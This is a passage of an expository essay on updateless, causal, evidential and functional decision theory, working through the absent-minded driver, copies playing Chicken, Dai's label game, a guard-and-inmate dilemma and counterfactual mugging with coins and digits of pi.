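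Piccione and Rubinstein are not satisfied. They ask why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should assume that this has no bearing on what he does at the other, where he will be in an identical situation. A UDT agent would make the same objection to a CDT agent playing its twin.

They also describe a driver who assumes that whatever he decides now, he will do at the other exit too. If this driver keeps the weights of 3/5 and 2/5, he maximises

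3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3. But a driver who drives on only a third of the time should give the first exit a weight of 3/4, and so should choose again. His choice and his weights agree only at q = 4/9. That plan was worth only about 1.19 in the bar, compared with 4/3 for the best one. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and neither universally valid.

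The second way is flawed, however, because it treats the driver's decision as settling what he does at the other exit but not how likely he is to have got past the first. Adjusting the weights along with q does not fix the problem. The driver would then maximise (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q), which is highest near q = 0.53, and that plan was worth about 1.28 when judged from the bar. An average over exits still counts a trip twice if it reaches both, although the driver is paid only once.

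### What the weights are good for

The same double counting explains why the driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that before the trip he would consider 4/3 a fair price for abandoning it, but at an exit he would refuse the same offer. Suppose someone offers him 1.5 at every exit to end the trip there. A causal reasoner who expects to refuse at the other exit compares 1.5 with the 1.6 he expects from his plan, and refuses. A policy of accepting is worth 1.5 and a policy of refusing at most 4/3, so a UDT agent accepts.

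The weights are still right for some purposes. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a passenger who can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each exit. The car leaves the road at each exit with probability 1/2, and every ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. A ticket bought at the first exit wins with probability 1/4, for an average loss of $5. A ticket bought at the second wins with probability 1/2, for an average gain of $20.

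A passenger who can't tell the exits apart reaches the second exit half as often as the first, so the probabilities of being at each are 2/3 and 1/3. The chance of winning is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and a ticket is worth $33.33, which is more than it costs. Calculating from the prior also favours buying, since buying at every opportunity gains $5 per trip on average. Counting the longer trips twice is correct here because the passenger makes two separate bets on them.

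Another way to set the weights, which Piccione and Rubinstein consider, is to divide the probability of each whole trip equally among the exits the driver reaches. With q = 2/3, he leaves at the first exit on a third of his trips and reaches both on the rest, so the first exit gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so a causal reasoner would abandon the best plan.

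A traveller who uses these weights can also lose money on side bets. Suppose a chance event leads with equal probability to a road with one stop or a road with two, and the traveller can't tell the stops apart. At every stop, someone offers a bet that gains $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the other. The second method gives probability 1/2 to the one-stop road, so the traveller always accepts, and ends up either $1.10 richer or $2 poorer.

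Board shows in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that the agreement between planning and acting can fail if the decision points do not divide into separate groups, each containing the points that the driver cannot tell apart. In one such variant, the plan that is best in advance is not optimal when the driver acts.

### Why the driver can keep to the plan and the Chicken players cannot

In both problems, the same procedure runs twice, and the best policy chooses the best odds for it. The problems differ in whose payoff the two runs affect. The driver's selves share a single payoff, so anything one gains, the other gains too. If a small change in q at both exits would bring no improvement, neither would the same change at only one exit.

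At the best mix in Chicken, a player that goes straight instead of swerving gains 2.5 but lowers its copy's expected payoff by the same amount, from 3.375 to 0.875. A UDT agent takes both effects into account because its copy runs the same program and so affects it in the same way. A CDT agent counts only its own gain.

Swapping the rows and columns leaves Gilboa's table unchanged, because both agents always get the same payoff, but it changes the Chicken table by putting a 1 where there was a 6. If the Chicken players each received the sum of the two payoffs, they would each get 6 when both swerved, 7 when exactly one did, and 0 in a crash. Against a copy that swerves with probability 7/8, swerving and going straight would then both have an expected payoff of 6.125, so a CDT agent would no longer have a reason to prefer going straight.

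*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that when players share one utility function, their best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, so each can follow it for ordinary reasons. In the discussion, the post's author suggests that such players adopt the simplest equilibrium with the highest expected utility and keep to it however their beliefs change during the game. Because nobody has an incentive to cheat, they don't need to prove theorems about each other's minds, as UDT's usual formulation requires. This would work for the driver and for passengers in the same car, but copies playing Chicken do have an incentive to cheat.

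### When causal choice can support the best policy

A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it finds no act causally better than those the policy prescribes. The driver's plan is ratifiable, given the weights of 3/5 and 2/5. More generally, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every policy that was best in advance is ratifiable if the agent weights each situation in proportion to how often it expects to be there and treats its acts elsewhere as fixed.

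*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, a post by Jessica Taylor, points out that this kind of stability is necessary for the best policy but not sufficient. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The best plan is always to drive on, which gets 2. But a driver who expects always to leave is sure that he is at the first exit. He reasons that if he drove on, he would leave at the next exit and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1.

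Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the theorem extends beyond exact copies. They let other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a similar player, depend on the agent's policy in almost any way. They count a policy as best in advance if it has the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it, which is an evidential standard. They then look for beliefs about the agent's location that would make this policy ratifiable under CDT.

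Chicken shows what such beliefs have to include. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original player or the copy, and cares only about the original's payoff. If both players are expected to swerve 7/8 of the time, swerving gives the original 2.75 if the agent is the original and 3.375 if it is the copy, an average of 3.0625. Going straight gives the original 5.25 or 0.875, which also average 3.0625. The best mix is now ratifiable, but only because the agent and its copy care about the same payoff. An agent that cares about its own payoff, whichever player it is, still goes straight.

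In some of the results, the agent can model the dependence exactly as simulations of itself. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory between two awakenings, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and copied the majority choice with probability 5/6.

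Six of the seven versions of Dorothea are therefore simulations, and she gives probability 1/7 to being the real one. Judged in advance, her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and this policy is ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy she could have. Cooper and colleagues thus show that causal choice can permit the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will find it.

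Dependence can take other forms. It may be continuous, meaning that small changes in the agent's policy make only small changes in what depends on it. Simulations can then approximate it as closely as one likes, and ratifiable policies of the approximations approach the best policies. If the dependence is also differentiable, the agent doesn't need literal simulations. It can weight the possibility of being each of the other parts of the world by how strongly that part responds to small changes in its policy. Every policy that was best in advance is then ratifiable.

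The approach fails when the dependence is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a decision problem with a single best policy in advance, but no reasonable theory of self-location makes that policy ratifiable. A theory counts as reasonable here if it meets two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and expect its act to make that copy's act more likely. Second, it must give no credence to situations that its policy rules out.

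The dice have to be independent as well. In one of their examples, an agent may pay $1 for either of two boxes or take neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take, choosing at random if it took neither. With independent dice, the agent should pick a box at random, for an average gain of $0.50. If the simulation's choice always matches the agent's, any box the agent takes is empty, so it should take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it wants to buy one.

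The same thing happens in Chicken if the copies' dice always show the same number. They do best by swerving every time, which gives them 3 each. An agent that is unsure which player it is, and cares only about the original, would still go straight, because the average of 6 and 1 is 3.5, which is more than 3. A UDT agent follows the diagonal rule and swerves.

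## Copies given different roles: choosing an action or a whole policy

The copies in Chicken needed dice because nothing distinguished them. If each copy sees a different label, their shared program can assign a move to each label, and they no longer need the dice. In 2010 Wei Dai used a game with labels to show that the first version of UDT had a flaw.

In Dai's example, an agent learns that someone has just copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Both want the same outcome, so neither has any reason to cheat.

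In the first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent considers only the observation it has received and asks what would follow from each output it could give for that observation. It weighs outcomes by the prior, but it fills in its policy one entry at a time. Copy 1 therefore has to work out what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. Dai considers both possible answers:

1. Copy 1's choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A. By symmetry, its choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Both options are then worth $0.
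2. Copy 1's choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, its choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options are then worth $10, so copy 1 needs some rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first option in the alphabet, and it chooses A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way, uses the same rule and also chooses A. They get nothing.

In UDT 1.1, the repaired version, each copy first sets its number aside and compares the four possible mappings.

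| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings are tied, and the copies again break the tie in the same way, but now they are choosing a mapping instead of an option. Both choose the second row, so copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B. Copies without numbers could do no better than each toss a coin, for an average of $5.

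UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there is no tie. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes someone who tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent thinks its counterpart will choose $20 with probability q, whatever the agent itself chooses. Asking for $20 is then worth $20 × q and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − q), so a UDT 1.0 agent asks for $10 if q is below one third. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies "always $20" and "always $10" and asks for $20.

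*UDT1.01*, a later review of the theory, treats the agent's selves in different situations as players in one large game who share a utility function. Such a game can have one Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another, and a player who adjusts only its own move can get stuck in the worse one. Choosing the whole policy at the start avoids this but takes far more computation. With two possible observations at each of ten steps and two possible actions, an agent has 1,023 situations to plan for and 2^1023 policies to compare. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy one can invent an environment that rewards it and punishes all the others.

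### Could a better mathematical intuition have saved the first version?

Dai's argument assumes that the agent must treat the two numbers alike, but UDT 1.0 does not strictly require this. In McAllister's account, the agent's mathematical intuition assigns a probability M(X, Y, E) to each history E, given that the program returns Y on input X, and the formalism does not determine these probabilities.

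One reply to Dai was that a suitable M solves the label game by making copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it chooses A. Copy 2 likewise chooses B. Each copy's belief is true, and would remain true if someone changed that copy's own choice.

A critic called this cheating, since whoever wrote down this M already knew the answer. If you can choose M freely, you can make an agent take any action in any problem, including the worst one. The defender then proposed three conditions that don't mention winning. M must predict with certainty what would follow from each choice, the agent must get the utility it expects, and M must correctly describe what would happen if someone altered one copy's choice and left the other alone. In the label game, only two versions of M meet all three conditions,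 and the agent earns the $10 with either.

These conditions amount to requiring that the copies be in a Nash equilibrium without randomising. This is enough in the label game, where both such equilibria are good, but not in the game with the coin, where an agent that is certain its counterpart will ask for $10 asks for $10 itself, gets it, and is right that asking for $20 would have got nothing. Two versions of M succeed, and the builder would also have to give both copies the same one, which requires a tie-breaking rule like the one in UDT 1.1. The critic's more basic complaint was that a mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for working out consequences, so nobody should pick its results separately for each game.

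What UDT 1.0 can do also depends on whether M works with proofs or probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob, who run the same program, are again in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter privately tells each which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

One participant in a discussion of UDT offered this game as one that UDT 1.0 cannot solve by proof. An agent told to press button 1 cannot prove that the payoff is $500 if everyone told to press 1 does so, because the payoff also depends on the other player, who may have received a different instruction. A UDT 1.1 agent can prove that the mapping "press the button you are told to press" yields $500.

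Another participant couldn't see the difficulty, since obeying seems better whatever the other player does. This is right if the agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. Let a be the probability that the other player obeys if the agent does, and b the probability that it obeys if the agent doesn't. Obeying is worth $100 + $400 × a, and disobeying is worth $100 × b. Obeying is therefore better unless the agent is certain that the other player will do the opposite of whatever it does. A CDT agent obeys too, so the game is only a problem for an agent that insists on proof.

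### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* applies Dai's discovery to functional decision theory, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with roles. Someone copies a deterministic agent, randomly makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate, and tells each its role. The copies cannot communicate. The inmate's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
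|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position. Defecting dominates for both, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that does not yet know its role has an even chance of each, so it values a policy at the average of the two payoffs:

| Policy | Inmate's payoff | Guard's payoff | Average |
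|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

UDT 1.1 therefore prescribes cooperating in both roles.

In the main formula of Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure for the observation it has made, so a new observation changes which output it intervenes on. The guard therefore considers changing what the procedure returns for "you are the guard". This doesn't change the output for "you are the inmate", because a program can return different moves for different roles. With the inmate's move held fixed, defecting gets the guard 6 instead of 4, or 0 instead of −4, depending on that move. The inmate reasons in the same way, and both defect.

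The post addresses the objection that some deeper computation might determine both outputs. A shared computation wouldn't help, because intervening on one output cuts its link to everything upstream and so doesn't change the other output. For the same reason, two agents that each approximated the same ideal theory defected.

This argument has a gap, however, because it counts only the guard's own payoff, as an agent would if it had updated on being the guard. The post says it is unclear whether the paper's formula involves such updating, and assumes for the sake of argument that it doesn't. But an agent that has not updated on its role must also count the cases where it is the inmate and gains from its copy's cooperation as the guard. The guard's cooperation raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 3.5 if the inmate's move is fixed at cooperating, and from −0.5 to 0.5 if it is fixed at defecting.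 So without updating, the formula prescribes cooperation even when the agent chooses for one role at a time, and it prescribes defection only if the agent updates on its role.

The post's title is still right about the formula, which fails in Dai's label game on either reading. Intervening on copy 1's output leaves copy 2's output fixed. If the agent thinks copy 2's output is equally likely to be A or B, its two options are tied, and both copies break the tie in the same way. An agent that knew it would play the label game would not want to use the formula.

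If the guard and the inmate learn their roles before choosing, they both defect even when they choose whole policies. The guard's best policy is "cooperate only as inmate", which gets it 6, and the inmate's is "cooperate only as guard", which gets it 5. Each follows its own best policy and therefore defects.

The agent must also treat its copy's policy as depending on its own. An updateless CDT agent does not, so it defects in both roles here, as it did in the twin game MacDermott and colleagues analysed.

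After the post appeared, a commenter, Menotim, pointed out a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents choose among policies in their preferred version of FDT. They add that this matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, though not in the ones the paper discusses. The post's author accepted the correction and sketched how such a version might work. The graph would contain a node for the policy, upstream of every individual decision, and the agent would intervene on that node. Such an agent cooperates as guard and as inmate, and it wins the label game. The criticism therefore applies to the formula in the main text but not to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. The same change fixed the same fault in UDT 1.0.

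### Binding oneself before and after learning the role

As in the ordinary twin game, a CDT agent would bind itself to cooperate before the copying, when the rule is worth 3.5 on average instead of −0.5. After the copying, it would refuse to bind itself, even if it didn't yet know its role.

A copy that already knows it is the guard has even less reason to accept. Binding itself to cooperate would lower its payoff by 2 if the inmate cooperates and by 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate would lose the same amounts by binding itself to cooperate. If each copy chooses a binding rule after learning its role, maximizing its own payoff while holding the other's move fixed, each will bind itself to defect.

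An EDT agent that knows its role might still cooperate if it thinks the other copy will probably make the same move. Let p be the probability that the other copy matches the agent's move, whichever move that is. The guard expects 8p − 4 from cooperating and 6 − 6p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The inmate's threshold is the same, since the guard's extra 1 doesn't change the difference between any two payoffs.

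This also gives the copies a good reason to expect their choices to match, because a program that ignores an irrelevant constant faces the same problem in either role. In the label game, the same sort of reasoning makes the copies fail, because two copies that treat their labels as interchangeable will choose the same option. An agent has to look at the whole game to know whether similar reasoning helps, and UDT 1.1 does this by comparing complete mappings.

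### Chicken with labels

In Chicken, labels raise the copies' best average payoff from 3.0625 to 3.5. Under the policy "first label goes straight, second swerves", the first copy gets 6, the second gets 1, and they never crash. The reverse policy is just as good, so the copies again rely on their shared rule for breaking ties.

Copies whose coin tosses are independent can assign themselves labels if they can exchange messages. Each tosses a coin ten times, reads the result as a binary number and sends it to the other, and the copy with the lower number takes the first label. They tie in one game in 1,024 on average, and can then both swerve. If their tosses always match, exchanging messages doesn't help, because each copy can already work out what the other would send.

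The copy with the second label has the worse role, but it still has an ordinary reason to follow the policy. If the first copy goes straight, the second gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. A CDT agent in this position would swerve if it thought the other was more than 3/4 likely to go straight. Once both copies expect each other to follow the policy, neither needs a commitment to do so.

Dai posed a harder version in which the two agents are otherwise identical but have different preferences from the start. Each chooses C or D. If they choose alike, both get 0. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other 5, depending on who chose C. Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on one outcome. The copies in Chicken avoid this difficulty because they compare policies as though neither had seen its label. Both are then indifferent between the two best policies, so they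 can use an arbitrary shared rule to choose one.

### When one role pays for the other

Suppose the copy with label 1 can give up 10, in which case the copy with label 2, which has nothing to decide, receives 30. The policy of giving up 10 has an average payoff of (−10 + 30)/2 = 10, and the policy of refusing has an average payoff of 0. Under UDT 1.1, the copy with label 1 should therefore give up the 10, even though it can see its label. It should still do so if the amount were 29.

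This is much harder to accept than the earlier cases. The guard and the inmate both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and the swerving driver would only hurt itself by going straight. Here the copy with label 1 gets −10 if it follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Its connection to the other copy gives it no selfish reason to pay, because refusing doesn't imply that the other copy will harm it.

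What a selfish agent would bind itself to depends on when it gets the chance:

| When the offer to bind comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Accepts: worth 10 | Accepts: worth 10 |
| After the copying, before the labels | Refuses: worth −5 | Accepts: worth 10 |
| After seeing label 1 | Refuses: worth −10 | Refuses: worth −10 |

In the middle row, the CDT agent counts a 50% chance of having to pay 10 and no benefit, because its promise doesn't affect whether the other copy would pay. The EDT agent takes its own acceptance as proof that the other copy accepts too. UDT prescribes paying at all three times, but the first is the only time when all the agents in the table agree.

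An agent that cares equally about both copies has a simple reason to pay, since the two together gain 20. Even a CDT agent with that utility function would pay after seeing its label, without any commitment. *UDT1.01* describes the agent's various selves as sharing one utility function if they don't update, but each caring only about its own situation if they do. So the recommendation to pay depends on what the agent is assumed to value as well as on how it chooses.

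*Where do selfish values come from?* considers how one might build a selfish agent that uses UDT. One proposal is to let the agent's utility function change as it learns. The agent begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Before the labels appear, it cares about both copies and wants whoever gets label 1 to pay. When it sees label 1, it stops caring about the other copy and refuses to pay. It would therefore want to rewrite itself beforehand to prevent this change in its values.

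Another proposal is to write a detailed description of one individual into the utility function when the agent is created. The agent's values then stay fixed, but both copies care about whoever fits the description. Suppose the utility function gives weight w to the copy with label 1 and 1 − w to the other. Paying is worth −10w + 30(1 − w), which is positive only if w is below 3/4. If w is above 3/4, the copy with label 1 keeps its 10, and the copy with label 2, which runs the same program, agrees that it should.

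Humans are not born with any such description of themselves, as the same post observes, yet it seems plausible that they have selfish values. Someone who cares only about themselves, whoever they turn out to be, would have welcomed the policy before the labels appeared, when it was worth 10 to them. Once they have label 1, they can agree that the policy was a good one to adopt and still ask why they should accept a loss for a benefit that goes to someone else. Under UDT, they should keep judging the policy by the prior, but a person who rejects that standpoint gains nothing by adopting it now.

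## Counterfactual mugging: keeping a commitment that nobody made

In counterfactual mugging, an agent gives up money and nobody receives anything in return, whereas the copy with label 2 received 30 when the copy with label 1 gave up 10. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a perfect predictor called Omega, who never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of this only when Omega appears, explains the terms, reports that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the $100.

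Nesov also rules out some easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so even if physics produces many parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them, and the agent can't pay on the assumption that another version of it is collecting the $10,000.

Before the coin flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so a UDT agent pays. CDT and EDT agents have already updated on the result of the flip. They refuse because paying would cost them $100 without causing or indicating anything good.

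Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor for paying to be the better policy. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent's policy is to pay, and b the probability that it predicts payment if the policy is to refuse. Paying is then worth $5,000 × a − $50 and refusing $5,000 × b, so paying is better if a − b is more than 0.01. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, it only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time. With a perfect predictor, UDT recommends paying any amount below $10,000, since even at $9,999 the policy has an expected value of 50 cents.

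### Dai's program for the case

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models the problem as a short program P that takes the coin as its input. Dai swaps the sides, so here the agent has to pay on heads. The program works as follows:

1. Set the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the coin is heads, run the agent's program S on the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", subtract $100 from the balance.
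3. If the coin is tails, run Omega's prediction routine on S and the input "heads". If the routine returns "give $100", add $10,000 to the balance.

The agent maximises the average of the final balances from the two runs. If S gives the money and Omega foresees it, the balances are $0 and $10,100, for an average of $5,050. If S keeps the money, both balances are $100, so the average is again $4,950 lower.

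When S receives the input "heads", the run with tails stays in the sum with its full weight of one half. That run never calls S on "heads" directly, but it still depends on what S would return for "heads", because the prediction routine computes that output.

The result also depends on M, the agent's mathematical intuition. Dai assumes that, according to M, returning "give $100" makes the routine more likely to return it too, "by a sufficiently large margin". With these payoffs, the threshold is one percentage point. If the routine ignored S and picked its answer at random, the agent would keep its money.

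### One offer and three agents

Using Nesov's labels, suppose that Omega has told three agents that the coin landed tails. The first learned the terms a day before the toss and signed a contract that Nesov suggests, under which it loses $1,000 to a third party if it refuses Omega. The second also learned the terms in time to sign but never got round to it. The third first heard of Omega after the toss.

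| Theory | Signed before the toss | Could have signed but did not | First heard after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| UDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Signing the contract before the toss is worth $4,950 to a CDT or EDT agent, provided that Omega has not yet made its prediction. That condition matters to the CDT agent for the same reason as with the transparent boxes. After signing, the agent pays the $100 because refusing would lose it $1,000. Without the contract, refusing would lose it nothing. UDT treats all three agents alike, and none of them needs the contract.

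The second agent shows why UDT has to mean hypothetical precommitment. Its earlier self had good reason to commit but did not, so if only actual commitments counted, it would keep its money. The third agent is a harder case because it never knew the terms without also knowing how the coin had landed.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* therefore asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. Someone reading about the problem today can give each side of the coin a probability of one half, but the third agent learned about the toss and its outcome together. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) notes that people who apply UDT to the problem supply this prior themselves. They start with a coin that has landed tails and reason back to a state in which it could have landed either way. Supplying the prior seems harmless for a fair coin, but it is a substantial assumption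 in some of the cases below.

### Does the branch that did not happen matter?

A commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by asking how you would feel if the coin had landed heads and Omega told you that you had missed out on $10,000 because its simulation of you refused to pay. The commenter argues that you would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that if you want to be that sort of person, you had better pay when asked. A defender of CDT can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that it can be worth having a disposition to act irrationally.

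A symmetric version of the game provides a better argument for UDT. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to end up with $9,900, while one that refuses on both sides gets nothing. So ignoring the other side can leave an agent worse off however the coin lands. This argument doesn't quite carry over to Nesov's game. In the symmetric version, an EDT agent might pay after seeing the coin, because paying is evidence that it would have paid on the other side and will therefore receive the $10,000. In Nesov's game, an agent that pays can't receive any money afterwards.

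The mugging also resembles ordinary situations more than it seems to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob, who understands how she thinks. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is one half and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card and accepts the 25-cent loss, because the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high.

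The best argument for refusing the mugger is that the $4,950 is an average over two branches, and the agent knows that one of them did not happen. It is circular to justify caring about that branch by saying that caring does better on average, because the average already includes the branch. A defender of UDT can reply that the refuser also begs the question by assuming that only the observed branch counts. The defender can add that Omega's request makes no sense without the other branch, since nobody thinks you should give $100 to a stranger who offers no such story. That is true, but it only explains why Omega is asking and doesn't show that the agent should pay.

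The case for paying therefore depends largely on what the agent values. An agent that cares about both branches in proportion to their prior probabilities has a straightforward reason to pay, just as the copy with label 1 did if it cared about both copies. An agent that cares only about what actually happens has no such reason. Nesov, who had already changed position more than once, was unsure what humans should do. Nesov trusted the theory more than the human brain, but wrote in a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) that the brain probably erases its preference about the other branch once it learns the outcome.

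Another commenter on the original post compares the mugging to a favour. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, spending $100 of his own money, and the ticket loses. Several readers think you owe him the $100. But you will see Bob again and may want his help, and he might have given you the prize even if you would never have repaid him. Without these features, the sense of obligation is much weaker.

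### A coin made of mathematics

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega reports that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because it is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit. An agent that has not worked out the digit may think odd and even equally likely, so the expected-value calculation is the same as with the coin, but the digit could never have been odd. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that this impossibility makes a difference.

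Omega must now work out what the agent would do if a mathematical truth were false. The next digit is 5. Suppose the agent's program computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. The program would pay if Omega ran it unchanged, but Nesov's Omega replaces the result of the program's test for oddness with "false" and runs the rest. The altered program does not pay, so the agent gets nothing.

Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if this digit of pi were even. Omega's answer depends on how someone programmed Omega. One can objectively determine what the program would do if *told* that the digit was even, by running it on that input. But an agent that can check the digit itself may just discover the error.

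*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for paying even after checking. Suppose an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the mugging, and the AI will get the resulting utility. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when Omega asks, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, so it writes a successor that pays, even though the successor may by then find the digit's value as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. To agree with the program it would have written, an agent must therefore keep a "logical prior", a fixed set of weights on mathematical possibilities, including those it can now refute.

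One participant in the discussion proposed a way for Omega to evaluate an agent that checks the digit. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses", because a false premise implies anything. Omega could go by whichever proof is shorter. This works best when the digit is much harder to compute than the agent's response. If the "coin" were something as simple as whether 1 equals 1, even a CDT agent would have worked it out beforehand and never committed to paying.

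### Which ignorance should count?

The successor argument assumes an earlier agent that didn't know the digit. But a factory could build an agent with the first million digits of pi already in its memory. This agent has no past self that could have made a commitment before knowing the digit, and the digit could never have been different. The advice to act as you would have precommitted to act doesn't help this agent, because it would have to decide which facts to pretend not to know.

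Dai presses this point in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent that wants paperclips controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the millionth digit of pi been even, an agent that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. Dai asks how far to take this reasoning, since one could also ask what deal you would have made if you did not know that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

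Nesov first answered that agents who coordinate should set aside only the knowledge they do not share. Both agents can compute the digit, he reasoned, so the paperclip agent should use it and keep control. Dai then asked whether the agent, before it could compute the digit, should accept an offer to become one that would give up control. Accepting seems right, since it gives an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of 10¹⁰. Nesov changed position several times and ended up not knowing which decision was correct, and Dai was similarly unsure.

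UDT doesn't resolve this problem, because it takes the prior as given. Let h be the prior probability of the outcome in which Omega rewards payers. With a perfect predictor, paying is better if h × $10,000 is more than (1 − h) × $100, that is, if h is above 1/101 (just under 1%). If the factory-built agent uses its designer's ignorance as its prior, h is one half and it pays. If it uses the first beliefs it ever had, h is zero and it refuses. It maximises over policies correctly in both cases. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one that can. But the stupid agent, if asked to design the smart one, would make it pay.

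One way to draw the line is to update on calculations but not on observations. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, finds updatelessness sensible for empirical facts but not for logical ones, and is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so a fully updateless agent would have to choose its policy before thinking much, when its beliefs might be very poor. An agent that updates on calculations avoids this problem. It pays when Omega uses a coin but refuses when Omega uses a digit the agent has already calculated, even though, before calculating the digit, it would have wanted to bind itself to pay.

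The prior can also lead an updateless agent to refuse to pay when the coin is ordinary. A commenter on Nesov's original post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33%. An agent that started with p at 40% refuses even when it can see that it has met Omega, because it still uses the 40% to evaluate its policy. Newcomb's Revenge has the same structure.

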